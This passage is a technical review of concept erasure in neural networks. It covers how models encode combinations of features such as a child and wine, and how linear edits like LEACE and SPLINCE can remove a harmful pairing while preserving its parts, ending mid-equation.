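# Removing harmful combinations of features from neural networks while keeping the features

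## What it means to remove a pairing and keep its parts

Concept erasure edits a trained neural network so that it no longer represents or produces some chosen content. Most work erases one concept at a time, such as nudity or a particular painter's style. Some concepts, however, are harmful only in combination. For example, the operator of an image generator may allow it to depict children and to depict wine, but never children drinking wine. The operator then needs an edit that removes the combination while keeping each concept. Whether such an edit exists depends largely on how the network represents the combination.

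Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, gave this problem a formal definition. Their main example is a theme they label "underage drinking": "kids", "drink" and "wine" are harmless concepts, and the prompt "kids drink wine" yields an image that is not. They write a combination as a conjunction of concepts,

m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ,

where ∧ stands for "and". A theme d is a label that covers many such combinations, so "boys drink beer" falls under underage drinking too. The task is to change the generator's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that images of theme d become much less likely, while the generator keeps "nearly equal capability" on every other theme.

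In the simplest case, a pairing m has two concepts as its parts, written m = c₁ ∧ c₂. Underage drinking, for example, can be treated as the pairing of "drinking wine" and "child". Almost all of the difficulty is in keeping the parts, because a generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would completely remove the pairing.

In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) define a pairing as a candidate for removal if each concept is safe alone but the image generated from both is unsafe. They collected 51 such pairs, including syringe with white powder (drug use) and child with arcade (underage gambling). The largest group, 14 pairs, falls under hate speech and discrimination. Much of the harm in these images comes from social convention, and a new meme can make an innocent pair offensive, so no fixed list will stay complete. A similar problem arises in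 text, where a language model may need to keep a concept for its harmless uses and lose it for its harmful ones.

### Features, probes and generators

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "child" or "wine". Researchers often assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that a point further along that direction has more of the feature. Early support came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", suggesting that a single direction represents gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that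 behave this way and several that do not. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

To find out what a layer represents, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so its success is evidence that the layer represents a feature as a direction. Failure is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The activations did encode the state of the board, but by whose stone was on each square rather than by its color. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a pairing has been removed, since the layer may still represent it in a form the probe didn't test.

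Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, usually on a small amount of data. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour.

Work on this subject often involves language models and joint image-text embedding models. A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A joint image-text embedding model turns pictures and captions into vectors in one shared space, where the vectors for a matching picture and caption point in similar directions. The best known is CLIP. The CLIP score, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is a common measure of whether an image shows what a prompt describes.

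A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The early steps determine most of the composition. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) could predict the rough layout of a Stable Diffusion image from activations in the first step, when the provisional picture showed nothing recognisable. They could move objects by editing activations early on, but could change only the style in the middle of the process and only fine texture near the end. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) put the turning point at about 11% of the way through for SD3.5-Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. Quite early steps therefore determine whether a child and a wine glass appear in the same picture, and Nie and colleagues target those steps in their fine-tuning.

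### Deletion, inability and suppression

"Removing" a pairing can mean deleting its internal representation, so that nobody could recover the pairing from the activations. It can also mean removing the network's ability to produce the pairing, so that no input makes the network produce it, or suppressing it at the output, so that it does not reach users in ordinary use. Papers on erasure and unlearning shift between these goals, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

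Suppression is the easiest to achieve and the most common. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, notes that methods of this type can act on the input, on the hidden activations or on the scores from which the model picks its next word. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), classifies most gradient-based methods, which adjust the parameters by further training, as behavioural suppression, meaning that the model stops giving the answer under standard prompts but the knowledge may persist in the parameters. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports an example from experiments on small models that identify which attributes an input contains. Training drove the output for one attribute down, but in one group of the models, restoring a saved constant, the output's bias term, brought detection back.

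Image generators show the same gap on a larger scale. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one concept at a time. After an edit with UCE, a method that rewrites the layers connecting the prompt to the image, a classifier found the erased concept in only 4.4% of images from plain prompts. When the researchers searched for an artificial input vector that would bring the concept back, the figure rose to 71.2%. With gradient ascent, which trains the model directly away from the concept, the figure was 0.6% under the same search, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Lu and colleagues describe the UCE result as avoidance and the gradient ascent result as destruction.

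Even retraining from scratch on cleaned data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce what was removed. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training set and still end up with a model that draws something very like him, because the model generalises from what remains. Nie and colleagues make the same point with Superman, whom a model might assemble from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape". For the same reason, Bogen and colleagues regard child-safety filtering of training data as possibly necessary but not sufficient.

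The three goals differ more for pairings than for single concepts. Suppose a generator adds a child because the prompt mentions a child, and wine because the prompt mentions wine. It can then produce the pairing by representing only the two parts. Such a model has no separate representation of the pairing to delete, and it can still produce the image.

Refusals create the opposite conflict. A system that declines to show children drinking has to detect children drinking, so it needs the representation that deletion would destroy. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about output filters, which must contain information about Spiderman to block him. An operator who runs the model on its own servers may reasonably prefer a good filter, but one who publishes the parameters has more reason to remove the ability from the model itself, since users can remove a filter.

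### Present together, or belonging together

A syringe and white powder form a co-occurrence pairing, which is present whenever both appear in the same image. A red square is a bound pairing, which is present only if the same object is both red and square. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses the standard example of two images, one with a red square and a blue circle, the other with a blue square and a red circle. Both images contain red, blue, a square and a circle, but only the first contains a red square.

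Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn this into a definition. The feature code F of a scene is a list with a 1 for each feature that appears anywhere in it and a 0 for each that does not. The object code O does the same for objects, where an object is a particular set of features. The two scenes above have identical feature codes and different object codes. Anyone who has O can work out F, but not the other way round. For a representation Z, such as the activations of one layer, it follows that

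I(O; Z) = I(F; Z) + I(O; Z | F).

I(O; Z) is the mutual information between O and Z, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. The first term on the right is the information Z gives about which features are present. The second is the additional information Z gives about how those features group into objects.

A co-occurrence pairing depends only on whether both features' entries in F are 1, but a bound pairing also depends on the second term. If that term is zero, nothing in the activations distinguishes a red square beside a blue circle from a blue square beside a red circle, so an edit to those activations that blocks the first scene also blocks the second.

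Underage drinking is usually formalised as a co-occurrence of concepts, although the term means that the child is the one drinking. At a family dinner where the parents have wine and the child has juice, "child" and "drinking wine" are both present, so the conjunction c₁ ∧ c₂ is true of the scene, but nobody would call it underage drinking. Nie and colleagues treat a combination as the co-occurrence of its concepts' features in an image, so an edit that removed exactly that combination would remove the family dinner too. Co-occurrence is an acceptable criterion for some targets. For example, a syringe next to white powder suggests drug use whoever is holding it. For other targets, the operator has to specify a relation, such as who is drinking, and the edit then needs a representation that distinguishes the child from the adult.

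### Five tests for a removal

A removal succeeds if it meets five conditions, each of which is easy to measure badly: the pairing is gone, other wordings of it are gone too, each part still works on its own, other pairs that share one of the parts still work, and the pairing does not return easily.

A model can avoid a harmful combination simply because it fails to draw both concepts. Zhang and colleagues count an image as a failure only when it contains both concepts and conveys the harmful meaning. By this measure, the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 avoids failure on 58.5% of harmful prompts. But it draws both concepts in only 48.6% of cases, and it avoids the harmful meaning in just 14.7% of those. Most of the 58.5% therefore comes from images that are missing at least one of the concepts.

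The conditional figure has its own weakness for co-occurrence pairings. An edit that almost always keeps the two concepts apart still scores zero if the few images that contain both are all harmful. It also helps to check whether the edited model can still combine two concepts that are harmless together, as Zhang and colleagues do with 500 safe prompts.

The obvious way to check that the parts survive is to prompt for each one alone. Nie and colleagues also compute an Erase-Retain Score, the change in CLIP score for the combination divided by the change for its parts. A high value is supposed to indicate a clean separation. But the ratio can mislead on its own, because an edit that lowers the combination's score by one point and the parts' score by a tenth of a point gets a 10 even though it has barely erased the combination.

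An overlapping pair is a harmless pairing that shares one part with the erased one, such as a child with lemonade or an adult with wine. A model may pass the test on single parts, producing a good portrait of a child and a good still life of a bottle, but fail on overlapping pairs. Nie and colleagues therefore test cats in other styles and other objects in sketch style after erasing "cat in sketch style". Zhang and colleagues measure collateral damage only on prompts that contain neither part, so a good result does not show whether overlapping pairs survive. There is reason to expect damage to concepts close to the target, since *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "cup" cut accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% in every edited model.

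Wording matters because many erasure methods train on particular prompts. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), prompts with related meanings but different words can reactivate a concept that such a method has erased. A pairing can be reworded in more ways because either part may vary. For example, "minor sipping alcohol at a party" shares no words with "child drinking wine". Nie and colleagues fine-tune on one combination per theme, then test on 99 others by generating five images for each and having people judge all 495.

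The last test is whether the pairing can be brought back by a search for unusual inputs, like the one Lu and colleagues ran, or by a little more training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that after an edit had suppressed a memorised secret in language models, training on the secret restored it in one to three steps, depending on which part of the network the edit had changed. A probe could read the secret perfectly throughout. Fifty steps of training that did not involve the secret failed to restore it, so the edit prevented accidental recovery but gave very little protection against a deliberate attempt.

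A model that keeps both parts may learn to combine them quickly even if it has never represented the combination before, so fast relearning may be only weak evidence that any of the pairing survived the edit. The natural baseline is the number of steps needed by a model whose training data never contained the pairing.

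## Ways a network can encode which features go together

In a network with one neuron for each color and one for each shape, a picture of a red square and a blue circle activates the same four neurons as one with the colors swapped. The problem of telling such pictures apart is called the binding problem, and many proposed solutions began as theories of the brain.

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), von der Malsburg argued that several difficulties of conventional brain theory arose because it described which cells were active but had "no way to express relations between active cells", such as two cells representing parts of the same object.

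People seem to face a version of the problem too. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that the visual system registers colors, shapes and other features early and in parallel, and that attention then joins the features at each location into an object, one location at a time. In one experiment, six people searched cards showing up to 30 colored letters. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search time. When it was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, they appeared to check the letters one by one, at about 60 milliseconds each. The theory also predicts "illusory conjunctions", in which people wrongly combine the features of objects they are not attending to. Expectations limit these errors, so even an inattentive person is unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. According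 to a review by Kristjánsson (2020), later research has supported some parts of the theory and corrected others.

Each solution to the binding problem encodes a pairing of features differently, and the encoding determines what someone would have to edit to remove that pairing.

### Additive codes

In an additive code, the vector for a pairing is the sum of the vectors for its parts. With four neurons for red, blue, square and circle, in that order, the possible objects are:

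- red square: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- blue circle: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- blue square: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- red circle: (1, 0, 0, 1)

The first two add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

No part of this code is specific to red squares. Silencing the red neuron would also affect red circles, and silencing the square neuron would also affect blue squares. An edit would have to change how later neurons respond to the code. For example, a later neuron could add the red and square activations and fire only if the total exceeds 1.5, and the edit could block that neuron's downstream effects. This may be enough for a co-occurrence pairing, which requires only that both parts are present. It causes false alarms for a bound pairing,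 because the same neuron fires for a blue square beside a red circle.

Additive codes need few neurons. Eight colors and eight shapes take 16, and a third property with eight values takes only eight more. Additive codes also generalize well, since a network that has learned "green" and "triangle" separately already has a vector for a green triangle. This also makes an unwanted pairing difficult to remove, because its vector is available for as long as the network keeps both parts.

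### Conjunctive codes

A conjunctive code gives each pairing its own representation. In the simplest version, the four neurons stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The first picture becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Silencing the first neuron removes the red square but doesn't affect the other three objects, including the red circle and blue square, which each share a feature with it.

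However, the edit removes more than the connection between the two features. The first picture becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which represents only a blue circle. The network loses the other object's redness and squareness too, because this code does not represent them separately. An operator who wanted a model to recognise the child and the wine in a picture without connecting them could not achieve this with a purely conjunctive code.

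Giving each combination its own neuron also takes many neurons. Eight colors and eight shapes need 64, and a third property with eight values raises the number to 512, compared with 24 in the additive code. Each neuron has to learn from examples of its own combination, so what the network learns about red squares does not carry over to red circles. A network might therefore use such neurons only for combinations that occur often. Treisman and Gelade similarly suggested that, in people, long practice at finding a green T might create a single "green T" detector.

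*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, compares codes by what a later neuron can select by weighting and adding activations. Suppose a neuron should fire for red squares and blue circles, but not for blue squares or red circles. With the conjunctive code, it only needs positive weights on the neurons for red squares and blue circles. With the additive code, no set of weights works. The weights for red plus square and for blue plus circle would each have to exceed the neuron's threshold, while those for blue plus square and for red plus circle stayed below it. This is impossible because the first two totals add up to the same sum as the last two.

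Olah also points out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on the conjunctive code, by adding the activations of the red-square and red-circle neurons, although the code has no red feature. Because the probe relies on the red-square neuron, its success is not evidence that "red" exists separately and would survive the removal of red squares, though someone planning an edit could easily read it that way.

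### Composition and superposition

A network can also represent many pairings with few neurons. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which four neurons represent 16 colored shapes, as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers. If the code uses all 16 patterns, each neuron is active in eight of them. Silencing one neuron to remove the red square would therefore change the patterns for eight colored shapes, most of them unrelated to red squares. The code can also fail when two objects appear together, because their combined pattern may be the pattern for a third.

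Olah uses this code and the additive code to illustrate two strategies, composition and superposition, that people often confuse under the name "distributed representation". Composition represents an object as a combination of independent features. Superposition stores more features than there are neurons by using overlapping directions.

The two strategies draw on the same limited capacity. A group of m binary neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be at most m. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ items, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step. For example, ten neurons could represent ten features that combine freely, or 1,024 items that never occur together.

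Networks can mix the strategies because most features are absent from most inputs. Many combinations of features are therefore so rare that a network can use their patterns to store something else. A harmful pairing may well be one of these rare combinations, and its pattern could then overlap with that of an unrelated feature.

### Mixed selectivity

Recordings from animals suggest that brains often use a code between the additive and conjunctive extremes. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity.

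A neuron that simply adds the features it responds to may not distinguish which features go together. Take a neuron with a response of 1 to red and 1 to square, and two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a red circle and a blue square. If the neuron adds features, it responds with 2 to the red square, 0 to the blue circle and 1 to each of the other two objects. Assuming that responses to separate objects also add up, both pictures produce a total of 2. If its response to a red square is 3 instead, the first picture produces 3 and the second still produces 2, so the neuron distinguishes them. According to a 2022 review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, purely additive mixing doesn't guarantee the advantages of nonlinear mixing, and researchers have found purely additive mixing only marginally in recordings.

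*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes a clear case of nonlinear mixing. In a navigation task, animals had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to work out which way to turn. The correct direction was an "exclusive or" of the two cues, so neither cue was informative alone. Some neurons were active for only one combination of remembered and visible cues, and a relatively small number of these neurons represented the correct direction accurately.

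Such neurons may exist even for combinations that no task depends on. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixed codes make representations more reliable and efficient in general, and predicts that brains use them widely. If artificial networks benefit in the same way, they might represent some pairings separately without a specific reason to learn them.

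Mixed codes are promising for removal. In the example, the extra 1 in the response to red squares is the neuron's share of the interaction component, which is what remains of a pairing's vector after subtracting the contributions of its parts. Removing only this share would lower the response from 3 to 2 and preserve the responses to red and to square, whereas silencing the whole neuron would also remove its responses to red circles and blue squares. Neurons in real populations mix features in different proportions, so the edit would have to follow a direction across many neurons. It would also leave the additive part of the code in place, and a later layer could still use that part to detect that red and square were both present.

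### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky gave a general method for binding any two vectors. One vector represents a role, such as a position in a sentence, and the other represents the filler of that role, such as a word. Their tensor product contains every product of one number from the filler and one from the role. For a filler (f₁, f₂) and a role (r₁, r₂), it is

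(f₁r₁, f₁r₂, f₂r₁, f₂r₂).

The vector for a whole scene is the sum of the tensor products of its pairs.

In the two pictures, the shapes can serve as roles and the colors as fillers. If each color and shape has a neuron of its own, with red and square both written (1, 0), and blue and circle both written (0, 1), then "red square" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the result is exactly the conjunctive code. But the method also works when the vectors overlap. Let red be (1, 1), blue (1, −1), square (1, 0) and circle (0.6, 0.8). Then:

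- red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8) = (1.6, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8)
- blue square + red circle = (1, 0, −1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8, −0.4, 0.8)

The totals differ, so the code preserves which color belongs to which shape. Smolensky proved that the filler of each role can be recovered exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. To find the color of the square, one uses the vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product with "square" is 1 and with "circle" is 0. Taking its dot product with each half of the first total gives (1, 1), which is red. Doing the same with the second total gives (1, −1), which is blue.

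An edit can use the same calculation. It checks whether the square's color is red and, if so, subtracts the red-square term (1, 0, 1, 0), leaving the blue circle unchanged. But if the check used the vector for "square" itself, the second picture would give (1.6, −0.4), which is blue plus 0.6 times red. Smolensky calls this error intrusion, and it grows as the role vectors become more similar. The edit would then subtract 0.6 times the red-square term from a picture with no red square, damaging the blue square.

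Tensor products generalize to new combinations, because any pair has a vector if its parts do. However, they need a unit for every combination of a filler unit and a role unit, so 100 of each requires 10,000 units. Vector symbolic architectures, a related family, avoid this by compressing each bound pair into a vector of fixed length, for example by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Dhayalkar (2026) notes in *Attention as Binding* that recovery then becomes approximate, and that storing more in the vector increases interference between the stored pairs. An edit aimed at one pair would therefore probably leave small errors in others.

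The choice of roles matters as much as the multiplication. If the roles are "color" and "shape", the code binds red to "color" and square to "shape". The two pictures then have the same total again, because nothing connects a particular color to a particular shape. Smolensky shows the same failure with strings of letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the pair of strings ab and cd has the same code as the pair ad and cb. Using each letter's right-hand neighbour as its role solves the problem.

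In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tried this kind of edit on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They treated the 64 board squares as roles, and "own stone", "opponent's stone" and "empty" as fillers. A probe built on tensor products read the board with 99% accuracy. To change what the network represented on one square, they replaced that square's term with a new one and converted the difference into a change in the network's activations. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They found almost no errors across 1,000 test positions, even when they changed several squares at once.

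Edits based on ordinary linear probes, which have a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state, worked about as well. The researchers could recover those directions from the tensor product probe, so pairings that appear to be encoded separately may be built from shared parts. The test was favourable because they searched for the best edit strength for each position. They also replaced one pairing with another in a single input, which is easier than preventing a pairing in every future input.

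### Slots, tags and timing

Another solution is to keep the objects apart. Wattenberg and Viégas describe codes in which a network writes each object into a different "slot" by multiplying its vector by a different matrix. In the simplest case, each slot has its own neurons. With the four-neuron additive code in each of two slots, the pictures become:

- red square and blue circle: (1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1)
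- blue square and red circle: (0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1)

The code inside each slot is still additive, so there is no red-square neuron to silence. An edit has to check in every slot whether red and square are active together, because an edit to the first slot alone would miss a red square in the second. The network can easily represent new combinations, but it needs more neurons as slots are added, and the number of slots limits how many objects it can keep apart.

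A network can also mark features that belong together with a shared tag. This suits transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because they keep a separate vector for each token (a word or word fragment). Wattenberg and Viégas report evidence that some transformers use such tags. In the phrase "a red square and a blue circle", the last two numbers of each vector could be the tag:

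- red: (1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0)
- square: (0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0)
- blue: (0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1)
- circle: (0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1)

For "a blue square and a red circle", red and blue swap tags. The four vectors add up to (1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2) either way, so the pairing is encoded only by which two tokens have matching tags.

Tags take up few dimensions and can join any two features, including features that never occurred together in training. But it is hard to remove one particular pairing with a permanent edit, because the tag (1, 0) that joins red to square in one sentence may join a name to a city in the next. Erasing the dimensions that hold the tags would destroy every pairing in the input. A targeted edit would have to compare the tags of "red" and "square" for each input and change one of them only if they matched.

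Von der Malsburg's own proposal relied on timing. Connections between cells would switch on and off rapidly, depending on how closely the cells' signals were correlated. In the best-known version of the idea, neurons for features of the same object fire together. The first picture would alternate between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the second between (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The same four neurons can therefore represent any new combination of their features. To remove red squares, one would detect when the red and square neurons fire together and disrupt only that coincidence, because silencing either neuron would remove its feature entirely.

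The evidence that brains bind features this way is disputed. The scheme is also harder to apply when objects share features, since a red square and a red circle both need the red neuron. Most artificial networks have no equivalent of individual spike timing, although a model that processes objects one after another similarly separates them in time.

### Why a search for features can miss a pairing

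Researchers have to find a pairing before they can edit it. They often look for features with dictionary learning, which searches a large sample of activations for a set of vectors that can be added together to reproduce those activations. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that codes for combinations could make this search give misleading results in several ways. Their arguments are mostly theoretical and use idealised networks.

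The same concept may appear more than once. In a slot code, "red in the first slot" and "red in the second slot" have different vectors, and dictionary learning would probably list them as two features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. An edit that removed only one would leave the others working.

Echoes could also make an accurate probe a poor guide to editing. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one. Toxic content then has one direction for the current token and another for the previous token. A probe trained only on activations at harmless final words could predict toxicity well from the second direction alone. But if the next word depends more on the first direction, subtracting the probe's direction would do little to prevent toxic text.

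A search may also miss a pairing entirely. If a network compresses tensor products into its activations, m basic features can produce m² vectors for pairs, so 1,000 features could produce a million. Many of those pairs would be too rare for dictionary learning to find in a sample of realistic size. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", whose parts might each be common enough to find even if the combination is not. They call such hidden representations "dark matter". A search might also miss tags, because their vectors could be effectively random from one input to the next.

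This is a particular concern for harmful pairings, because developers may have filtered them out of the data they use for the search. Not finding a feature for "child drinking wine" would then be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### Measuring binding without assuming a code

Huang and colleagues' definition of binding information avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on how a network represents objects. If the two pictures are equally likely, identifying which one is present takes one bit of information. The conjunctive code provides the full bit, and the additive code provides no information about which picture it is.

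To estimate this quantity in trained networks, Huang and colleagues generated images of 18 objects, each object having one of eight colors and one of eight shapes. They trained probes to predict which of the 64 possible objects were present, then used the probes' errors to calculate how many bits of uncertainty remained. One of the networks they tested was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image.

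The summary vector contained less than half of the binding information. After the researchers subtracted what the features alone could explain, a linear probe recovered 0.8% of the information about which features belonged together. A quadratic probe, which can multiply activations by one another, recovered 37.9%, and a deep neural network recovered 42.4%. The quadratic probe performed only slightly worse when the researchers built it from one set of weights for colors and another for shapes, which suggests that much of the recoverable information is structured like a tensor product.

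The patch vectors contained far more. A probe that could read patches selectively recovered 94.1%, and when the target object was in the image, the probe almost always focused on the patch showing it. Much of the binding therefore seems to depend on location, as in Treisman and Gelade's theory. Huang and colleagues caution that the network may not use all the information a probe can recover. Even so, the results suggest that deleting a single "red square" direction from the summary vector would leave nearly all of the information about which color belongs to which shape intact.

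## What a linear edit can remove

A linear edit multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix and adds a vector, both the same for every input. An operator can often build the edit into the network's existing weights, so it adds little computation. Researchers can also prove what a linear probe can read from the edited activations. For pairings of features, the same proofs show how much an edit must damage the individual features to remove the pairing.

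### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Activations linearly guard a label if no linear predictor of that label does better than a constant guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, gave an early formal treatment of the idea. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved that the condition holds exactly when the activations have the same mean for every value of the label. For a label z that is either 0 or 1, this is the same as zero covariance between z and every activation, because

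Cov(x, z) = P(z = 1) · (E[x | z = 1] − E[x]),

where x is the activation vector and E is an average over inputs.

A linear predictor's average output over a group of inputs equals its output at the group's mean, so if every group has the same mean, the predictor has the same average output for every group. Under any convex loss, which covers the usual losses, variation around that average can only make the predictions worse overall, so the best linear predictor is a constant.

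Many linear edits achieve this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations the least, as measured by mean squared distance. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. It then projects out the direction that covaries with the label and reverses the rescaling. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x and W = Σ^(−1/2), the edit is

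r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − E[x]),

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction W·Cov(x, z). In the original space, LEACE moves points along the direction Cov(x, z) until they reach the remaining subspace, usually at an angle rather than perpendicularly.

For a yes-or-no label, the edit removes a single dimension. In one test, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that BERT, a language model, produced for short biographies. Linear probes then predicted gender no better than chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags took 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable.

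*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that the standard way of steering a model away from a concept is the same as LEACE when the activations are already whitened and centred on zero. LEACE guarantees that the concept can't be linearly predicted from the edited activations, and that the edit moves them as little as possible. As *Hidden not Deleted* points out, this doesn't guarantee that any other task is preserved.

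### Erasing the label "both"

A small model shows what happens when the label is a pairing. Let a = 1 if a picture contains a child and b = 1 if it contains wine, and let a and b be independent fair coin flips. Suppose the activations are

x = μ + aα + bβ + abγ + noise,

where the noise is small and equally strong in every direction. The vector μ represents a picture with neither part. Adding a child changes the activations by α, adding wine changes them by β, and γ is the interaction component, the extra change when both are present. In an additive code, γ = 0.

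The label for the pairing is ab, which equals 1 in a quarter of the pictures. Those pictures have mean activations μ + α + β + γ, while the overall mean is μ + α/2 + β/2 + γ/4. The covariance is therefore

Cov(x, ab) = ¼(α/2 + β/2 + 3γ/4) = (α + β)/8 + 3γ/16.

This is not zero even if γ = 0. Pictures with both parts contain more "child" and more "wine" than the average picture, so the parts alone make the pairing partly predictable.

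Now take the additive code, with α and β orthogonal and equally long. LEACE on the label ab removes the direction α + β. To see what remains, rewrite the signal as

aα + bβ = ½(a + b)(α + β) + ½(a − b)(α − β).

The edit deletes the first term, so the activations now encode only a − b. This is 1 for a child alone, −1 for wine alone, and 0 for both together or neither. The edit therefore makes a picture of a child with wine indistinguishable from a picture with neither.

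The parts suffer badly. The usual measure of linear readability is R², the share of a label's variance that the best linear predictor explains. Before the edit it is about 1 for each part. Afterwards, for a, it is about

Cov(a, a − b)² / (Var(a) · Var(a − b)) = (1/4)² / (1/4 · 1/2) = 1/2,

and the same holds for b. The pairing is not completely hidden either. If a − b is 1 or −1, the picture can't contain both parts, and if a − b is 0, the chance that it does is one half, up from a quarter. A nonlinear probe could use this difference.

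### Preserving chosen labels

An obvious remedy is to require that the edit leave the parts alone. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add such a requirement to LEACE. Their method, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, looks for a matrix P with

P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y),

where z is the label to erase and y contains the labels to preserve. Among the matrices that satisfy both equations, it chooses the one that moves the activations least. A solution exists only if the two sets of covariance directions do not intersect, meaning that no direction other than zero is a combination of the first set and also a combination of the second. Otherwise the edit would have to delete a direction and leave it unchanged.

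The additive code violates this condition. Its covariances with a and b are α/4 and β/4, and four times their sum is α + β, the direction to be erased. SPLINCE could still preserve the covariance with a alone. The two equations then require Pα = α and P(α + β) = 0, so Pβ = −α, and the signal becomes (a − b)α. Its covariance with a is α/4, as before the edit, but the R² for a is still 1/2 because adding wine now cancels the representation of the child.

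If γ lies outside the span of α and β (the set of all their weighted sums), SPLINCE can preserve both covariances. Each part still becomes harder to read with a linear readout, in any code. A linear readout that recovered a exactly from the edited activations would have a covariance with ab of Cov(a, ab) = 1/8, but linear guardedness requires that covariance to be zero. Because the squared correlation between a and ab is 1/3, no linear readout can explain more than 2/3 of the variance in a once ab is linearly guarded.

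This limit on R² is higher for rare features. If each part independently appears in a fraction p of the inputs, the limit is 1/(1 + p), or about 0.99 when p is 1%. But the additive code has only two directions for its two parts, so after LEACE removes one direction, the R² for each part is about 1/2 however rare the parts are.

Holstege and colleagues also proved that if two edits remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either edit. SPLINCE therefore has no advantage over LEACE for such a classifier. It can make a difference when the later layers aren't retrained, which is usually the case in a language model or image generator.

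They tested that case on Llama language models, using LEACE and SPLINCE to try to remove gender stereotypes about professions ("plumber" versus "nurse") while keeping factual gender ("waiter" versus "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before editing and by less than 1 after either edit. The factor for factual gender was 15.71 before editing, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it was 19.02 before editing, 7.68 after LEACE and 13.43 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal in both models, but preserving a covariance did not keep the models' use of that signal constant.

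### Erasing the interaction instead

The label ab overlaps with its own parts. A better target is

t = (a − ½)(b − ½),

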